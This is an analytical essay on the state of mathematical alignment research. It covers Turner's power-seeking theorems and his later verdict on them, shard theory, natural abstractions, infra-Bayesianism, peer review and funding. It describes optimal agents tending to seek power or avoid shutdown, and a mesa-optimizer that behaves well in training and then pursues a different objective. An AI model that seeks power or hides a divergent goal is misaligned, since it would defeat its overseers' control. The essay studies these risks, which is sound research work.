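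POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) · E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)].

V* is the most reward the agent can collect starting from state s, and γ, which is less than 1, sets how much the agent values later rewards. The formula subtracts R(s), the reward for the current state, because the agent can no longer affect it, and the fraction in front keeps the total from growing without limit as γ approaches 1. If each reward is a random number between 0 and 1, candy has a power of 1/2, the average of one such number, and waiting has a power of 2/3, the average of the larger of two.

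Defining power let Turner check an intuition he might otherwise have taken for granted, that optimal policies tend to seek power. His doctoral thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), contains a counterexample. One action leads to a state with power 3/4 and another to a state with power 2/3, but the second action is optimal with probability 2/3 and the first with probability only 1/3. The more powerful state offers more choice, but it is a detour for most goals.

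The precise statement also made the work easier for others to study. In *Alex Turner's Research, Comprehensive Information Gathering*, another researcher describes spending a month on Turner's work. The researcher went through the theorems in detail and checked their understanding with Turner, but read few of the proofs.

### From optimal policies to trained systems

Turner and colleagues acknowledged that even superhuman trained systems are rarely optimal, but they expected their main conclusions to carry over and left the proof to future work. Early versions of the theorems assumed that every state's reward is drawn independently from the same distribution. By July 2021, Turner had removed this assumption by counting rearrangements instead. In 2022, he and Prasad Tadepalli removed the requirements that the agent be optimal, see the whole state of its environment and have finitely many options.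 They found that the results depend on whether one can redirect the decision-making process toward different outcomes by changing a setting such as the reward function.

These extensions still relied on counting. In *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong*, an essay from March 2024, Turner quotes a draft by Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope that shows how poorly counting can predict the results of training. Suppose a network learns to add four-digit numbers from a sample of the roughly 100 million possible problems. Almost all the functions that fit the sample give wrong answers to the remaining problems, so a count of functions predicts that the network will fail on them. In practice, trained networks do generalize to new problems. Belrose and Pope were criticizing a different argument, about AI systems that hide their goals, but Turner applied the criticism to his own work. He called himself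 "kind of an expert on irrelevant counting arguments", citing both of his power-seeking papers.

The count also depends on how one describes the environment. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, imagines replacing the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states where the agent does things like count sheep and can never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, the same theorems imply that most reward functions favor going there. Either this solves the shutdown problem very easily, or an intelligent agent would treat Dreamland much like being shut down, in which case we can infer little about what it will do from the number of states. The dessert example has the same weakness. If the agent can choose red, green or blue candy, three of the five endings are candy, and eating candy is now optimal for most rearrangements.

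Turner and colleagues partly anticipated the problem with counting in the original paper, where they noted that some rearrangements are more likely than others in practice because designers usually try to specify a good reward function. Their strongest claim was that optimal agents tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others, and they labeled it a conjecture. Thorstad argues that the theorems don't support a conclusion as strong as human disempowerment. Money would help most people achieve their goals, but most won't rob a bank to get it, because they care about other things too.

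### Turner's verdict

Turner could have changed direction sooner. In a long forum exchange, another alignment researcher told him that thinking about optimal policies at all was misguided, because an optimal policy for anything like the real world would require infinite computing power and so is a poor guide to systems that people can build. The researcher said they knew almost nothing about optimal StarCraft play but could still be sure that AlphaStar wasn't going to take over the world. Turner compared his approach to a physicist who treats a cow as a sphere to see how it rolls downhill, and adds the details later. The researcher replied that Turner had given his cow infinite weight, so his model predicted that the bottom of the hill would fall into a black hole. Turner later added a note to the exchange calling his failure to listen "a serious error".

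In May 2023 he added a warning to the top of *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, calling it "beautiful, correct in its narrow technical claims, and practically irrelevant to alignment". His main reason was that the theorems treat the reward function as the system's goal, whereas he had argued in developing shard theory that reward need not become a trained system's goal. In *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong*, he writes that confusing the two led him to misdirect "thousands of hours".

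In the note on the forum exchange, he says he still thinks the theorems reveal something interesting about agents that plan using internally represented goals. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) cites Turner and colleagues' results as the closest precedent for its own, and argues that such results are more likely to predict behavior if AI systems will have chances to gain absolute or nearly absolute power.

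Turner proved true theorems about the wrong object, but he didn't get that object from the mathematics, so his case supports Wentworth's principle less than it first appears to. The idea that reinforcement learning produces systems that try to maximize reward was already common in informal writing about AI risk, which his essay criticizes as both vague and mistaken. If he had waited to formalize, he would probably have kept the same idea in a form that was harder to attack. His critic could identify the weak assumption because it was stated in the definitions.

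The imprecise part of the project was the link between the theorems and trained networks, which the 2019 paper mostly left as an expectation. More precision there might have saved Turner much of the time. He would have had to state, before extending the theorems, what a trained network must do for them to apply, and then look for evidence that networks do this. A researcher can make such a statement early, without a theorem.

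### Probability and species

People who favor patience can point to the history of probability. In 1654 Blaise Pascal and Pierre de Fermat worked out how to divide the stakes of an interrupted gambling game, but mathematicians had no generally accepted axioms for probability until after Andrey Kolmogorov published his in 1933, in *Foundations of the Theory of Probability*. For most of those 279 years people used probability successfully in insurance, astronomy and physics. Chan, Lang and Jenner mentioned the same case when questioning whether alignment researchers need a formal theory of abstraction before they can make progress on other problems.

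Pascal and Fermat's foundations were loose, but their answers were exact numbers that a gambler could check. By contrast, the natural abstractions project in 2021 had a theorem but no numerical predictions to test.

A shard might remain a loose but useful idea, as a species has in biology. Charles Darwin noted in *On the Origin of Species* (1859) that no definition of a species satisfied all naturalists, and biologists still use several. Ernst Mayr proposed the best-known modern one in *Systematics and the Origin of Species* (1942), roughly a group of populations that interbreed with one another but not with other groups. It doesn't work for bacteria, which reproduce without sex. But naturalists could compare specimens and agree on most cases, whereas nobody has shown that two researchers examining the same network would pick out the same shards.

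These analogies are weak evidence because people choose them already knowing how the concepts turned out. Probability and species are famous partly because they proved useful. Biologists spent a long time on "vital force", a supposed ingredient of living things that they never made precise and eventually dropped. To estimate how likely a loose concept is to succeed today, one would need a list of concepts that were equally loose at the same age, including the forgotten ones. Even the successes don't indicate how long to wait, since probability took 279 years to become exact and species never did.

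### Formality by age

The five frameworks provide a more direct test, though a small one. If frameworks are informal because they are young, new ones should start out informal and become more precise with age. One might also expect experiments to come after definitions, as Wentworth planned.

| Framework | First presented | Main terms defined | First full proofs | First published experiments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
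| Infra-Bayesianism | 2020 | 2020 | 2020 | 2026, a small learning program |
| Natural abstractions | 2021 | 2021, then revised several times | 2023, by outsiders | None that tests the mathematical theory |
| Natural latents | 2023 | 2023 | By 2025 | None on a trained network |
| Shard theory | 2022 | "Shard" still has no agreed definition | None | 2023, the maze network |
| Brain-like AGI safety | 2022 | 2022, mostly in words | None | None designed to test it |

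Infra-Bayesianism contradicts the first expectation, because Kosoy and Appel's first posts already contained definitions and proofs. Someone who favors waiting could reply that they were extending learning theory, which others had spent decades making precise, while Wentworth had less to build on. That reply is reasonable, but it would mean that what matters is the maturity of the surrounding mathematics rather than the age of the framework.

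Wentworth's work fits the second expectation well, since it went from sketches in 2021 to bounds for finite systems by 2025. Byrnes's work fits it partly, since his account of social instincts became more detailed but did not become a program. Shard theory fits badly, with no agreed definition after four years. However, a framework matures only while people work on it, and Turner has since taken a job at Google DeepMind. Years of full-time work would be a better measure than calendar years, but nobody seems to have counted them for these projects.

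The experiments did not follow the expected order. Turner's team ran one within about a year of presenting a theory that didn't define its main term, while Kosoy and Appel's fully defined theory had no program for six years. The immaturity of Wentworth's theory is therefore a plausible reason why he had no proofs in 2021, but a weaker reason why he had no experiments.

Wentworth also had an answer to this. He thought that without the details he hadn't yet worked out, it was hard to know whether an experiment was measuring the right thing. The maze study illustrates the problem, since Turner's team found channels that follow the cheese but couldn't show that these channels were shards. But the team also learned, without needing a definition of a shard, that two of their expectations about the mouse's behavior were wrong.

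The explanation also needs a time limit, because without one its defenders can call any informal framework young. Wentworth's own target date for efficient algorithms was about mid-2022, more than four years ago.

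## Does the work lack outside review?

A lack of outside review might explain the gaps better than age does. Before a journal publishes a paper, an editor asks specialists, called referees, to judge it. They can insist on a definition, a missing step in a proof or another experiment. A researcher who posts a theory on a forum doesn't have to meet such demands.

The founders of the Alignment Forum chose a forum over a journal because they expected it to make peer review faster and more comprehensive. For the five frameworks, they were partly right. Outsiders found most of the serious problems described so far, and the authors usually accepted the criticism. But each check depended on a volunteer spending a lot of time, and some of the problems the authors acknowledged remain.

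### How the work gets checked

| Channel | Who checks | Pay | Time | Faults it tends to catch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forum comments | Any interested reader | None | Hours or days, if anyone looks | Counterexamples, overstated claims |
| LessWrong Review | Forum users | No standard fee | About a year | Posts that have aged badly |
| Long critiques | Usually one to three researchers | Usually none for the critique itself | Months | Hidden assumptions, theorems that don't support the headline claim |
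| Preprint servers such as arXiv | Nobody, apart from basic screening | None | Days | Off-topic or improper submissions |
| Conferences and journals | Referees, often authors of other submissions | Usually none | Months or longer | Errors in proofs, neglected earlier work |

Comments can work very well as outside review when a claim is exact. After Harwood and Gillen posted their counterexample under *Resampling Conserves Redundancy (Approximately)*, one of the theorem's two authors set aside that day to examine it. In the same thread, Wentworth and Lorell suggested a new way to measure error, and a reader pointed out that it made the redundancy conditions trivial. They then proposed a new inequality, but Lorell's numerical search refuted the most general version. They proved a narrower version after an evening of exchanges with a language model.

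The plans for the new Alignment Journal describe forum feedback as "extremely uneven" and note that all but the most popular work often gets no deep expert review.

LessWrong also holds a yearly Review to select the posts that have held up best over time, according to a notice on *Announcing ILIAD*. The Review can correct early enthusiasm, but users can vote on a post without working through its proofs.

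Long critiques have found the most problems, but they took a lot of work, which no editor had asked for. Soares questioned Wentworth during a trip that lasted about 36 hours, then took roughly a year to publish his review, and still didn't feel that he fully understood the mathematics. For most of that year, Wentworth knew about objections that his readers had not seen. Matolcsi studied infra-Bayesianism for several months before criticizing it, and Harwood and Gillen spent about 20 hours on the resampling proof before they found the flaw.

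arXiv's moderators don't check whether a theory's theorems are true, though the theory can look more official there than on a forum. Conferences use referees. ICLR (2026), a large machine-learning conference, reports 19,525 valid submissions and 76,139 reviews by 18,054 people, an average of more than four reviews per reviewer. Infra-Bayesianism has gone furthest through formal review, with a paper in the proceedings of the Conference on Learning Theory.

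### When the problems came to light

The table gives the time from publication until someone raised each problem publicly.

| Work | Problem | Who raised it, and when | Time | Author's response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power-seeking theorems, 2019 | Optimal policies are a poor guide to trained systems | A forum critic, then Turner himself in May 2023 | More than three years until Turner's warning | Resisted at first, later accepted |
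| Natural abstractions project, April 2021 | No major experiments | Chan, Lang and Jenner, March 2023 | Almost two years | Acknowledged, but kept theory first |
| Telephone theorem, 2021 | Doesn't show that the surviving summary is small | Chan, Lang and Jenner, March 2023 | Under two years | Accepted |
| Infra-Bayesian physicalism, 2021 | Restricts what an agent can want | Matolcsi's review, February 2023 | About 15 months | Kosoy sketched a version without the restriction |
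| Maximum-entropy result, 2022 | The proof was wrong | Wentworth, by March 2023 | Under 15 months | Thought the statement probably false |
| Shard theory, 2022 | "Shard" has no precise definition | Chan, December 2022 | Under a year | Turner agreed that the theory needed more precision |
| Byrnes's estimate of how much of the brain learns from scratch, 2022 | Included the thalamus and pallidum | Byrnes, 2024 | About two years | Revised the estimate |
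| Resampling theorem, August 2025 | False | Harwood and Gillen, October 2025 | About two months | Accepted within days |

This record can't include faults that nobody has looked for. Wentworth's work takes up half the table partly because several people studied it closely. Readers who studied the other work as closely might find as many faults there.

### Wrong proofs and vague claims

The resampling theorem was disproved most quickly because it stated an exact bound. A single calculated counterexample was enough to refute it, and no reinterpretation of the theorem could avoid that result.

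Harwood and Gillen found the flaw partly by luck. They trusted the proof after reading it, and noticed the flaw only because they were looking for a better bound. A conventional referee who only read the proof might well have approved it.

Verbal claims need more work before anyone can refute them. Soares found this with another of Wentworth's ideas, that markets are a better model of intelligence than single agents. Part of the argument was that a market may turn down a guaranteed gain. Soares reduced this to an example with two people and two offers. Alice refuses the first offer because she would lose $1, though Bob would gain $3. Bob refuses the second because he would lose $1, though Alice would gain $3. Accepting both would have left each of them $2 better off.

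The weakness is easy to see in that form. If Alice and Bob can pay each other on the side, or sign a contract before they know whom an offer will favor, they will take both trades. Wentworth began to change his mind during the conversation, though Soares had to explain the point several times. Soares thought turning an abstract claim into such a small example was much of the hard work of reviewing, and that too few people did it.

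A reviewer can't do this for every claim. Chan noticed within months that "shard" had no precise definition, so he couldn't show whether agents are made of shards. Harwood had a similar difficulty with the natural abstraction hypothesis in 2024. He found that a defender could explain away nearly any pair of systems with different concepts. Critics can identify vagueness quickly, but someone still has to supply the definition, and a critic who supplies one risks refuting a claim the author never made.

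NeurIPS referees did not catch a different problem with the power-seeking theorems. The theorems are correct, but they concern optimal policies, and the paper openly left the step to trained systems for future work. Referees mostly judge whether a paper supports its own claims, so they had little reason to object.

A lack of review does not seem to explain the missing experiments. Chan, Lang and Jenner proposed an experiment in their March 2023 review, and Wentworth liked the idea, but more than three years later no one appears to have published a test of the mathematical theory. Similarly, Turner accepted the criticism that shard theory lacked an agreed definition of a shard, but it still has none.

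A referee who can reject a paper might have had more effect than a critic on a forum, but only on authors who need the publication. An independent researcher whose funders don't require papers can post the work elsewhere. Lack of review therefore explains why errors survive better than it explains why nobody runs the experiments.

### What referees would add

ILIAD, a yearly conference on mathematical alignment research, began in 2024 and soon started its own refereed proceedings. In *Proceedings of ILIAD* (Gietelink Oldenziel and Riedel, 2025), the organizers reported that some academics find alignment research sloppy and say it reinvents old ideas and ignores the existing literature. They also reported that some alignment researchers find academia slow, too concerned with credentials and unwilling to tackle the hardest problems. The organizers saw substantial truth in many of these criticisms.

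The case against conventional review is strong for some of the five frameworks. Refereeing a theorem can take longer than refuting it in the comments, and qualified referees may not exist. If only about three people, two of them the authors, fully understood the original infra-Bayesian posts, an editor would have had almost nobody to ask. Wentworth objected that academia rewards results that are easy to defend over results that teach people more. The Alignment Journal's organizers similarly think machine-learning conferences overvalue short-term capabilities and undervalue long-term understanding.

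But referees would help identify earlier work that a paper has overlooked. Shard theory resembled an older series of posts about competing parts of the mind, and a referee who knew those posts could have asked Pope and Turner to explain what was new. Formal review also gets someone to read work that might otherwise attract no comments. And it gives funders who can't follow the mathematics, as Habryka couldn't follow Kosoy's, some evidence that a specialist has checked it.

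Having to satisfy specialists can also improve the writing, and Kosoy's newer papers are much easier for outsiders to check than the original forum posts.

### New places to publish

ILIAD's first attempt showed how hard outside review is to organize. About 120 people attended the 2024 conference, and the first issue, published in April 2025, contained nine workshop papers. The organizers randomly assigned each person who submitted a paper two others to review, so people often judged work outside their expertise. The work took more than eight months, which *Proceedings of ILIAD* describes as "way too long", while the resampling theorem was refuted in about a quarter of that time.

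For the second issue, tied to the August 2025 ODYSSEY conference, the organizers aimed to finish within two months. They offered reviewers $200 for a useful review and $400 for an excellent one. One reviewer of each accepted paper could earn another $100 for writing a *reviewer abstract*, a public summary of what the paper adds and where it is weak. The total came to about $850 a paper. The first reports arrived promptly, but reviewers were slower to answer the authors' replies after the conference. The organizers had not yet paid anyone when they described these results, and they couldn't separate the effect of the promised money from that of the conference deadlines.

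The published reviewer abstracts are more useful than a bare acceptance. Daniel Herrmann reviewed a paper on when an agent that follows a particular decision theory would choose to keep following it. He warned that the theorems rely on strong assumptions and that the proofs might seem anticlimactic to anyone expecting new mathematics. Rif Saurous reviewed a model of how general abilities emerge as networks grow. He pointed out that nothing in the model learns and that it was unclear which parameter values were reasonable. A similar note on what the Telephone theorem left unproved would have helped its early readers.

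The Alignment Journal grew out of this experiment. Its managing editors announced it in MacKinlay and Riedel (2026), *An Alignment Journal*. They hoped eventually to publish papers about a month after submission, and they plan to pay roughly $500 to $2,000 per review. Under one proposed scale, a reviewer gets $100 plus $20 a page, with double pay for excellent work and bonuses for speed and for writing the reviewer abstract. A standard review of a 20-page paper, delivered a week early, would earn $600.

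The Alignment Journal's reviewer pay is generous by academic standards. A journal described in Times Higher Education's *Can journals that pay peer reviewers succeed?* pays $100 a review, funded by charging authors £1,950 for each accepted paper. The Alignment Journal expects to spend about $3,000 a paper on reviewers and won't charge authors, so it depends on donors. Its organizers argue that this is small compared with the $50,000 to $200,000 it costs to produce a typical American research paper.

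The Alignment Journal began by inviting selected papers and planned to open submissions to everyone in October 2026. Neither the journal nor ILIAD's second issue appears to have published submission and acceptance totals. Kosoy is one of the journal's eight senior editors, which should make it easier to find competent reviewers for infra-Bayesian work, but someone else would have to handle her own papers.

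The new journal will be most useful to those of the five frameworks that already have theorems. It accepts theorems, formal frameworks and any "conceptual argument precise enough to be wrong". Its editors also want refutations, counterexamples and accounts of failed attempts at formalization, so Harwood and Gillen's result would be welcome. But the journal is unlikely to review cognitive science for now, which could exclude Byrnes's account of social instincts. The editors also reject, without sending it to referees, any study of a network's internals that makes no formal claim about what such findings can establish, which would probably rule out Turner's maze study as written.

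### Theories written with chatbots

While these venues were starting, forum moderators faced a growing number of posts written partly or wholly by chatbots. *Policy for LLM Writing on LessWrong* (2025) barred first-time writers from including any text written by a large language model (LLM). Established users could use AI as an assistant if they added significant value, checked every fact and vouched for the result. The policy suggested spending at least one minute on every 50 words. One commenter was confident that many new submissions were AI-generated and said they had become much harder to recognize in the previous month or two.

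The forum replaced most of these rules in 2026. Under the policy discussed in *New LessWrong Editor* (2026), authors must put text that a model wrote or heavily edited into a labeled block, while light editing needs no label. The site also uses automated detection. One moderator explained that a post should be its author's testimony, so if someone writes "I was surprised by this", readers should be able to assume that a person was surprised.

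Several users objected that the rule was too broad, including one who dictated posts and had a chatbot tidy the transcript. Another user with a similar method first reported that the results were as good as their normal writing, but later found the transcripts "basically useless" for other readers and rewrote nearly every sentence by hand. Authors can evidently misjudge the quality of such text even when they try to be careful.

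A more serious objection is that the policy allows arguments developed with a model's help, as long as a person writes the text. Someone can therefore get a complete theory of alignment from a chatbot, restate it in their own words and publish it without a label. One user said they cared far more about knowing whether AI had supplied the facts and arguments than whether it had written the sentences. Anyone who reviews a theory has the same concern, because a fluent argument takes just as long to check when a person has typed it.

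AI-generated posts take up the time of people who are willing to read unknown authors. *Wholly AI-generated posts should not be allowed on the EA Forum* is a complaint by a daily reader of a forum for effective altruism, a movement that also funds and discusses AI safety. The reader wanted to give newcomers a chance, but found that most of the long, complicated posts by new users with no upvotes were fully AI-generated. The forum had perhaps 15 to 20 posts a day, and even reading the titles was tiring. Giving each post a fair reading of ten minutes would take about three hours.

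That forum began trying automatic labels in July 2026, after authors' disclosures had proved unreliable. A preprint server for the social sciences paused most new submissions about AI for 90 days. Riedel expects editors at the Alignment Journal to reject poor submissions by hand at first, so that reviewers rarely see them. He doesn't know how soon the editors will need automated tools to keep up.

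These defenses can make it harder for unknown independent researchers to get their work read. Such researchers have no employer or past papers to point to, and they are the newcomers a tired reader is most likely to skip. In a comment on MacKinlay and Riedel's announcement, one reader suggested that authors put down a deposit to pay reviewers for rejecting worthless papers. When one of the organizers worried about how universities and other employers would react, the commenter proposed asking only independent researchers for the deposit.

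Formal proofs avoid part of this problem. When Lorell used language models to prove the natural-latents conjecture in 2026, a computer checked every step, and people only had to confirm that the formal statement was the right one. A newcomer with no reputation can get the same check for a proof in Lean, but somebody still has to spend hours reading a verbal theory of how values form.

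## Does working alone set the limit?

A reviewer can point out a gap in a theory, but someone still has to fill it. Developing an idea into a framework takes mathematics, experiments, a literature search and clear writing, and few people are good at all four. A theorist on a personal grant usually has no colleague to do the parts they are less good at. If the lack of colleagues is the main constraint, frameworks from organizations with more staff should have fewer gaps.

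Wentworth has argued for dividing the work, so that some researchers produce ideas and proof sketches while others prove, test and explain them. In their 2023 review, Chan, Lang and Jenner agreed that this can work very well, citing the invention of the transistor at Bell Labs. But Bell Labs employed both the theorist, John Bardeen, and the experimenter, Walter Brattain, while Wentworth had to wait for volunteers. It took about a year and a half for someone to fully prove the Telephone theorem, and no mathematician had come forward to tidy up his work on redundant information. The reviewers concluded that researchers shouldn't count on others to finish their ideas when nothing guarantees that anyone will.

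The critics split their review by task. Lang and Chan each proved a theorem. Chan also wrote most of the survey of related work, and Jenner worked out the list of claims and wrote most of the text.

### What other people finished

The table lists work that the original authors left undone, with the time until someone else did it.

| Missing part | Framework | Who supplied it | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
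| Full proof of the Telephone theorem | Natural abstractions | Chan | About a year and a half |
| List of separate claims | Natural abstractions | Chan, Lang and Jenner | Almost two years |
| Test of the mathematical theory | Natural abstractions | Nobody | More than five years so far |
| Beginner's introduction | Infra-Bayesianism | Gelb | About five years |
| Working program | Infra-Bayesianism | Aryal and colleagues | Almost six years |
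| List of separate claims | Shard theory | Chan | Under a year |
| Agreed definition of a shard | Shard theory | Nobody | Four years so far |
| Simulation of the compassion circuit | Brain-like AGI safety | Nobody | Almost two years so far |

Volunteers mostly completed or explained ideas the authors had already worked out. Aryal's team could write a program because Kosoy and Appel had defined what it should compute. A volunteer who wanted to simulate Byrnes's circuit would first have to decide how the brain tells friends from enemies. One who wanted to find shards would have to decide what a shard is. Extra staff don't help much with either task until the theory is clearer.

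The natural abstractions experiment is an exception, because Chan, Lang and Jenner's proposal was detailed enough for someone else to try. A collaborator with a few free months might well have run it.

A second person can also save time by knowing the literature. Wentworth became interested in how much information several variables redundantly share about some target. Researchers in a field called partial information decomposition had already listed the properties that such a measure should have, and proved that no measure can have them all. Wentworth told his critics that he didn't find that field useful because it deals with small systems, where he expected no satisfactory definition to exist. (His later theorems with Lorell, which use a different definition, need only two observed variables.)

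The critics found a closer relative in the *information bottleneck*, an established method for compressing data X into a summary T that still helps to predict some other quantity Y. It chooses the summary that minimizes

I(X; T) − β · I(T; Y),

where the first term measures how much of the data the summary keeps, the second measures how much it reveals about Y, and β sets the balance between them. One version of this method looks for the simplest such summary, which is close in spirit to Wentworth's idea of an abstraction. Had he started from it, specialists would have found his work easier to place.

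Clear writing is hard to delegate because the writer has to understand the work first. In *A rough and incomplete review of some of John Wentworth's research*, Soares mentions that Wentworth had other versions of one proof, supposedly with more detail, but Soares couldn't understand them and reviewed a simpler one. More rigor would not have helped Soares without a clearer explanation.

### Turner's burnout

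Turner has given the most direct account of why a framework stopped developing. A reader complained that shard theorists ignored the most interesting question, how rational agents emerge from collections of shards. Turner replied that he had more to write but "burned out before I could get past the 101-level content".

He stopped posting much and turned to experiments, starting with the maze network, and he gave three reasons. Readers kept telling him that everyone already knew the theory, or that they had invented it themselves, though he thought they didn't understand it. He felt he was failing to get many of his intuitions across. Theoretical progress had also come to seem less important, since he hadn't yet confirmed some basic suspicions about real systems.

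Turner had Pope as a coauthor and a group of younger researchers around him, so isolation doesn't explain why he stopped. He might have benefited from a colleague who could explain the theory to skeptical readers and take over some of the arguments. One researcher offered to interview him and write the introductory material, but by then he had moved on. He learned only later, from the forum's yearly review, that more people had valued the posts than he had realized.

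Chan wrote the clearest summary of shard theory, and one commenter called it a bad sign that it came from someone outside the team. Turner answered that the theory was informal but his predictions about the mouse were specific enough to grade. This is a fair defense of the experiment, but it didn't make the theory any easier to explain.

The move to experiments made it easier to share the work. When Peli Grietzer and Alex Turner reanalyzed the mouse's behavior, Grietzer did the statistics and wrote the draft, and Turner gave feedback and ran extra tests. The team had identified four features of a maze that seemed to predict where the mouse would go. The features overlap, so one can appear to matter only because it varies with another. Grietzer's analysis showed that one of the four was such an artifact, as the team had suspected.

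After joining Google DeepMind, Turner wrote that he was worn out by arguing about theory online and that he saw little value in further theoretical work, even in shard theory.

### What the grants ask for

The length of the grants might discourage slow work. Most of those with a stated term lasted between six months and a year, though Kosoy's 2023 grant lasted two years. In 2021, the Long-Term Future Fund gave Adam Shimi $60,000 for a year of independent research to help him move from theoretical computer science into alignment. In a year, a researcher entering the field has to learn it, produce something and apply for more money. The Telephone theorem went without a proof for longer than that.

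The fund's public reports put little pressure on grantees to finish their work, because fund managers write them to explain why they approved a grant, not to track its progress. Managers show each write-up to the grantee before publishing it, and they can pass an applicant who needs privacy to a private donor. Bergal, Habryka and colleagues (2021) announced in *July 2021* that public reports were now optional and that rolling applications had replaced fixed rounds. Rolling applications help someone whose money runs out at an awkward time, but optional reports make it harder for outsiders to see what a grant was meant to achieve.

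One of the managers of the Long-Term Future Fund (2023), answering questions about the fund's April 2023 grants, guessed that they make an explicit rough estimate of a grant's value in only 5 to 20% of cases. They often handle similar grants and reuse their earlier thinking.

None of the write-ups for the five frameworks appears to make payment conditional on a definition, a proof or an experiment. Wentworth, for example, received a larger grant in September 2022 although he had not yet run the major test that his 2021 grant was meant to prepare for.

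This freedom has advantages. A funder who insisted on an experiment in 2022 might have pushed Wentworth into running one he already believed would measure the wrong thing. But if neither a funder nor an employer asks for an experiment, whether it gets run depends entirely on the researcher's priorities.

Alex Altair, who runs a small research group called Dovetail, describes an even freer grant in *Report & retrospective on the Dovetail fellowship*. The fund gave him $60,000 and explicitly allowed him to keep it all as salary, though he planned to spend it mainly on other researchers. He wrote that he had not produced a result in three years of research. He took the funding as strong evidence of his ability, but only up to a point, because he had seen people repeatedly win grants for work he considered a poor use of the money.

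### Organizations have gaps too

Two well-known examples suggest that similar work done with an organization's support is no more complete than work done alone, so working alone is probably not the main problem.

In 2019 Evan Hubinger and four coauthors published *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, with support from MIRI. Training is a search for a network that scores well on some objective. They worry that the resulting network might itself search for actions that score well on its own objective, which might differ from the training objective. They call such a network a *mesa-optimizer*. It could behave well during training and then pursue a different objective.

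"Risks from Learned Optimization" defines an optimizer as a system that searches through possibilities using an objective explicitly represented inside it. This is more precise than the usual description of a shard, but the paper contains no theorems, no experiments and no method for finding such a search in a real network. Langosco and colleagues, who trained the maze networks, later showed that a network can competently pursue an unintended goal, but not that it does so by searching internally. Although "Risks from Learned Optimization" had five authors and the support of an institute, it left much the same gap as Turner and Pope's work.

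An organization can also make its work harder to check. In 2018, MIRI decided to keep most of its new research private by default, so outsiders could not find mistakes in it even if they had time. Turner, a frequent critic, complained years later that many common beliefs about alignment still came from the 2019 paper and related ideas.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit, has worked on a more mathematical problem. In *Formalizing the Presumption of Independence* (2022), Paul Christiano, Eric Neyman and Mark Xu studied *heuristic arguments*, which estimate a quantity without proving anything about it. The method is to assume that two things are independent, then correct the estimate when someone finds a connection between them.

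For example, about one number in 13.8 is prime near one million. If the primality of n and n + 2 were independent, both would be prime in about one case in 13.8², or 191. Correcting for some obvious connections between them takes two steps.

1. If n is odd, so is n + 2. Taking this into account doubles the estimate, to about one in 95.
2. Among any three consecutive values of n, only one leaves both n and n + 2 free of a factor of 3. Independence would have suggested 4/9 instead of 1/3, so the estimate falls by a quarter, to about one in 127.

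Christiano, Neyman and Xu wanted an algorithm that could do this for any well-defined quantity, including the chance that a neural network does something catastrophic. They listed properties such an algorithm should have but did not find one that has them all. The theory therefore still lacked its main algorithm, although several capable people were working on it full time.

ARC moved to experiments fairly quickly. In 2024 Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton tested ways to estimate how often small language models produce a very rare output. A method based on clever sampling beat one closer to ARC's theory. That result is useful, though disappointing for the theorists, and nobody has produced a comparable one for natural latents. An organization may be better than a lone researcher at getting a test done, even if it is no better at finding the right definition.

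Comparing the five frameworks doesn't settle whether working alone sets the limit. Three began with a pair of authors (infra-Bayesianism, natural latents and shard theory), and two mainly with one person (natural abstractions and brain-like AGI safety). The original authors supplied full proofs for only infra-Bayesianism and natural latents, both of which began with pairs. This is weak support for working in pairs, because two frameworks picked at random from the five would both belong to pairs 3 times out of 10.

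Even that overstates the evidence, because Wentworth developed two of the five frameworks and had already spent years on the subject when he and Lorell published their theorems. The frameworks are also in the sample because they became well known, so it leaves out lone researchers whose ideas failed and teams that broke up. Five cases are enough to rule out simple claims, such as that pairs always define their terms or that organizations always test their theories, but too few to measure how much difference a colleague makes.

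### Pairs, programs and a small group

Harwood and Gillen kept working on natural latents after refuting the resampling theorem. In an update from this period in *Alfred Harwood's Shortform*, Harwood reports numerical searches that Gillen ran while the two attempted a proof. Gillen used a family of distributions with a setting α, which is 0 when the two observations match perfectly and 1 when they are unrelated. When α was below about 0.1, the best deterministic latent copied one observation, and above that it was a constant. When α was above 1/3, the best stochastic latent did no better than the constant.

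These results did not prove the conjecture, but they suggested what a proof might have to look like. Wentworth and Lorell were also working as a pair when they published the false theorem, and both had seen numerical violations and dismissed them. Two people who share a theory can miss the same errors, so a second pair may help more than adding a third person to the first.

Mentoring programs have supplied some of the missing labor. Lang worked on the natural abstractions review during one such program, and Grietzer did some of his statistics in the same round. Matolcsi's critique of infra-Bayesianism also came out of a mentoring program. These programs seem particularly good at producing proofs, reviews and analyses of existing ideas, which a newcomer can finish in a few months.

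Restating someone else's work, which alignment researchers call *distillation*, suits newcomers for the same reason. One of Wentworth's critics suggested that most research should have a second explanation by someone with a different style. The critics added an *Appendix* to their review on which of Wentworth's many posts to read first, and one reader was pleased to finally have a single post to share that made people understand his work. Explaining can also help the explainer. The reader who found a shorter proof of Theorem 1 writes in *Stability of natural latents in information theoretic terms* that it began as an exercise for their own understanding.

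The value of a distillation depends on continued interest in the original work. One of the critics later judged their review good but perhaps not very useful, because people were discussing natural abstractions much less than before.

Altair tried to combine all this in a small group, the Dovetail fellowship. He received 14 applications, interviewed four people and accepted three. A fourth fellow came from an earlier project. He paid the fellows $25 an hour. By mid-February, about five months after he advertised the fellowship, he had spent about $24,000 on roughly 1,000 hours of research.

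| Output in the first three months | Number |
|---|---|
| Posts explaining existing research | 4 |
| Posts with original results, which Altair calls small | 2 |
| Posts with ideas not yet formalized | 2 |
| Papers | 0 |

Altair found that it took about three months just to bring people up to speed, as it had in his previous project. He thinks experimental projects can produce a paper in that time because the team can train a small model and report whatever happens. He believes mathematical work on the nature of agents needs longer, though he partly blamed his own inexperience.

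Altair let each fellow pick the project that interested them most, a choice he partly regretted. The group had four separate projects and little collaboration, and he couldn't keep up with the technical details of all of them. In hindsight, he thought some fellows would have been equally happy working on a shared problem, and he wished he had asked them to present their work to one another early on.

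He extended the fellowship by four months. Dovetail (2025) later advertised a new round, funded by the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, a British government agency. The round offered ten weeks in a group led by Altair and Harwood, with a possible extension to a full year. Ten weeks is shorter than the three months that Altair says people need to get started, so the extension matters more than the initial term.

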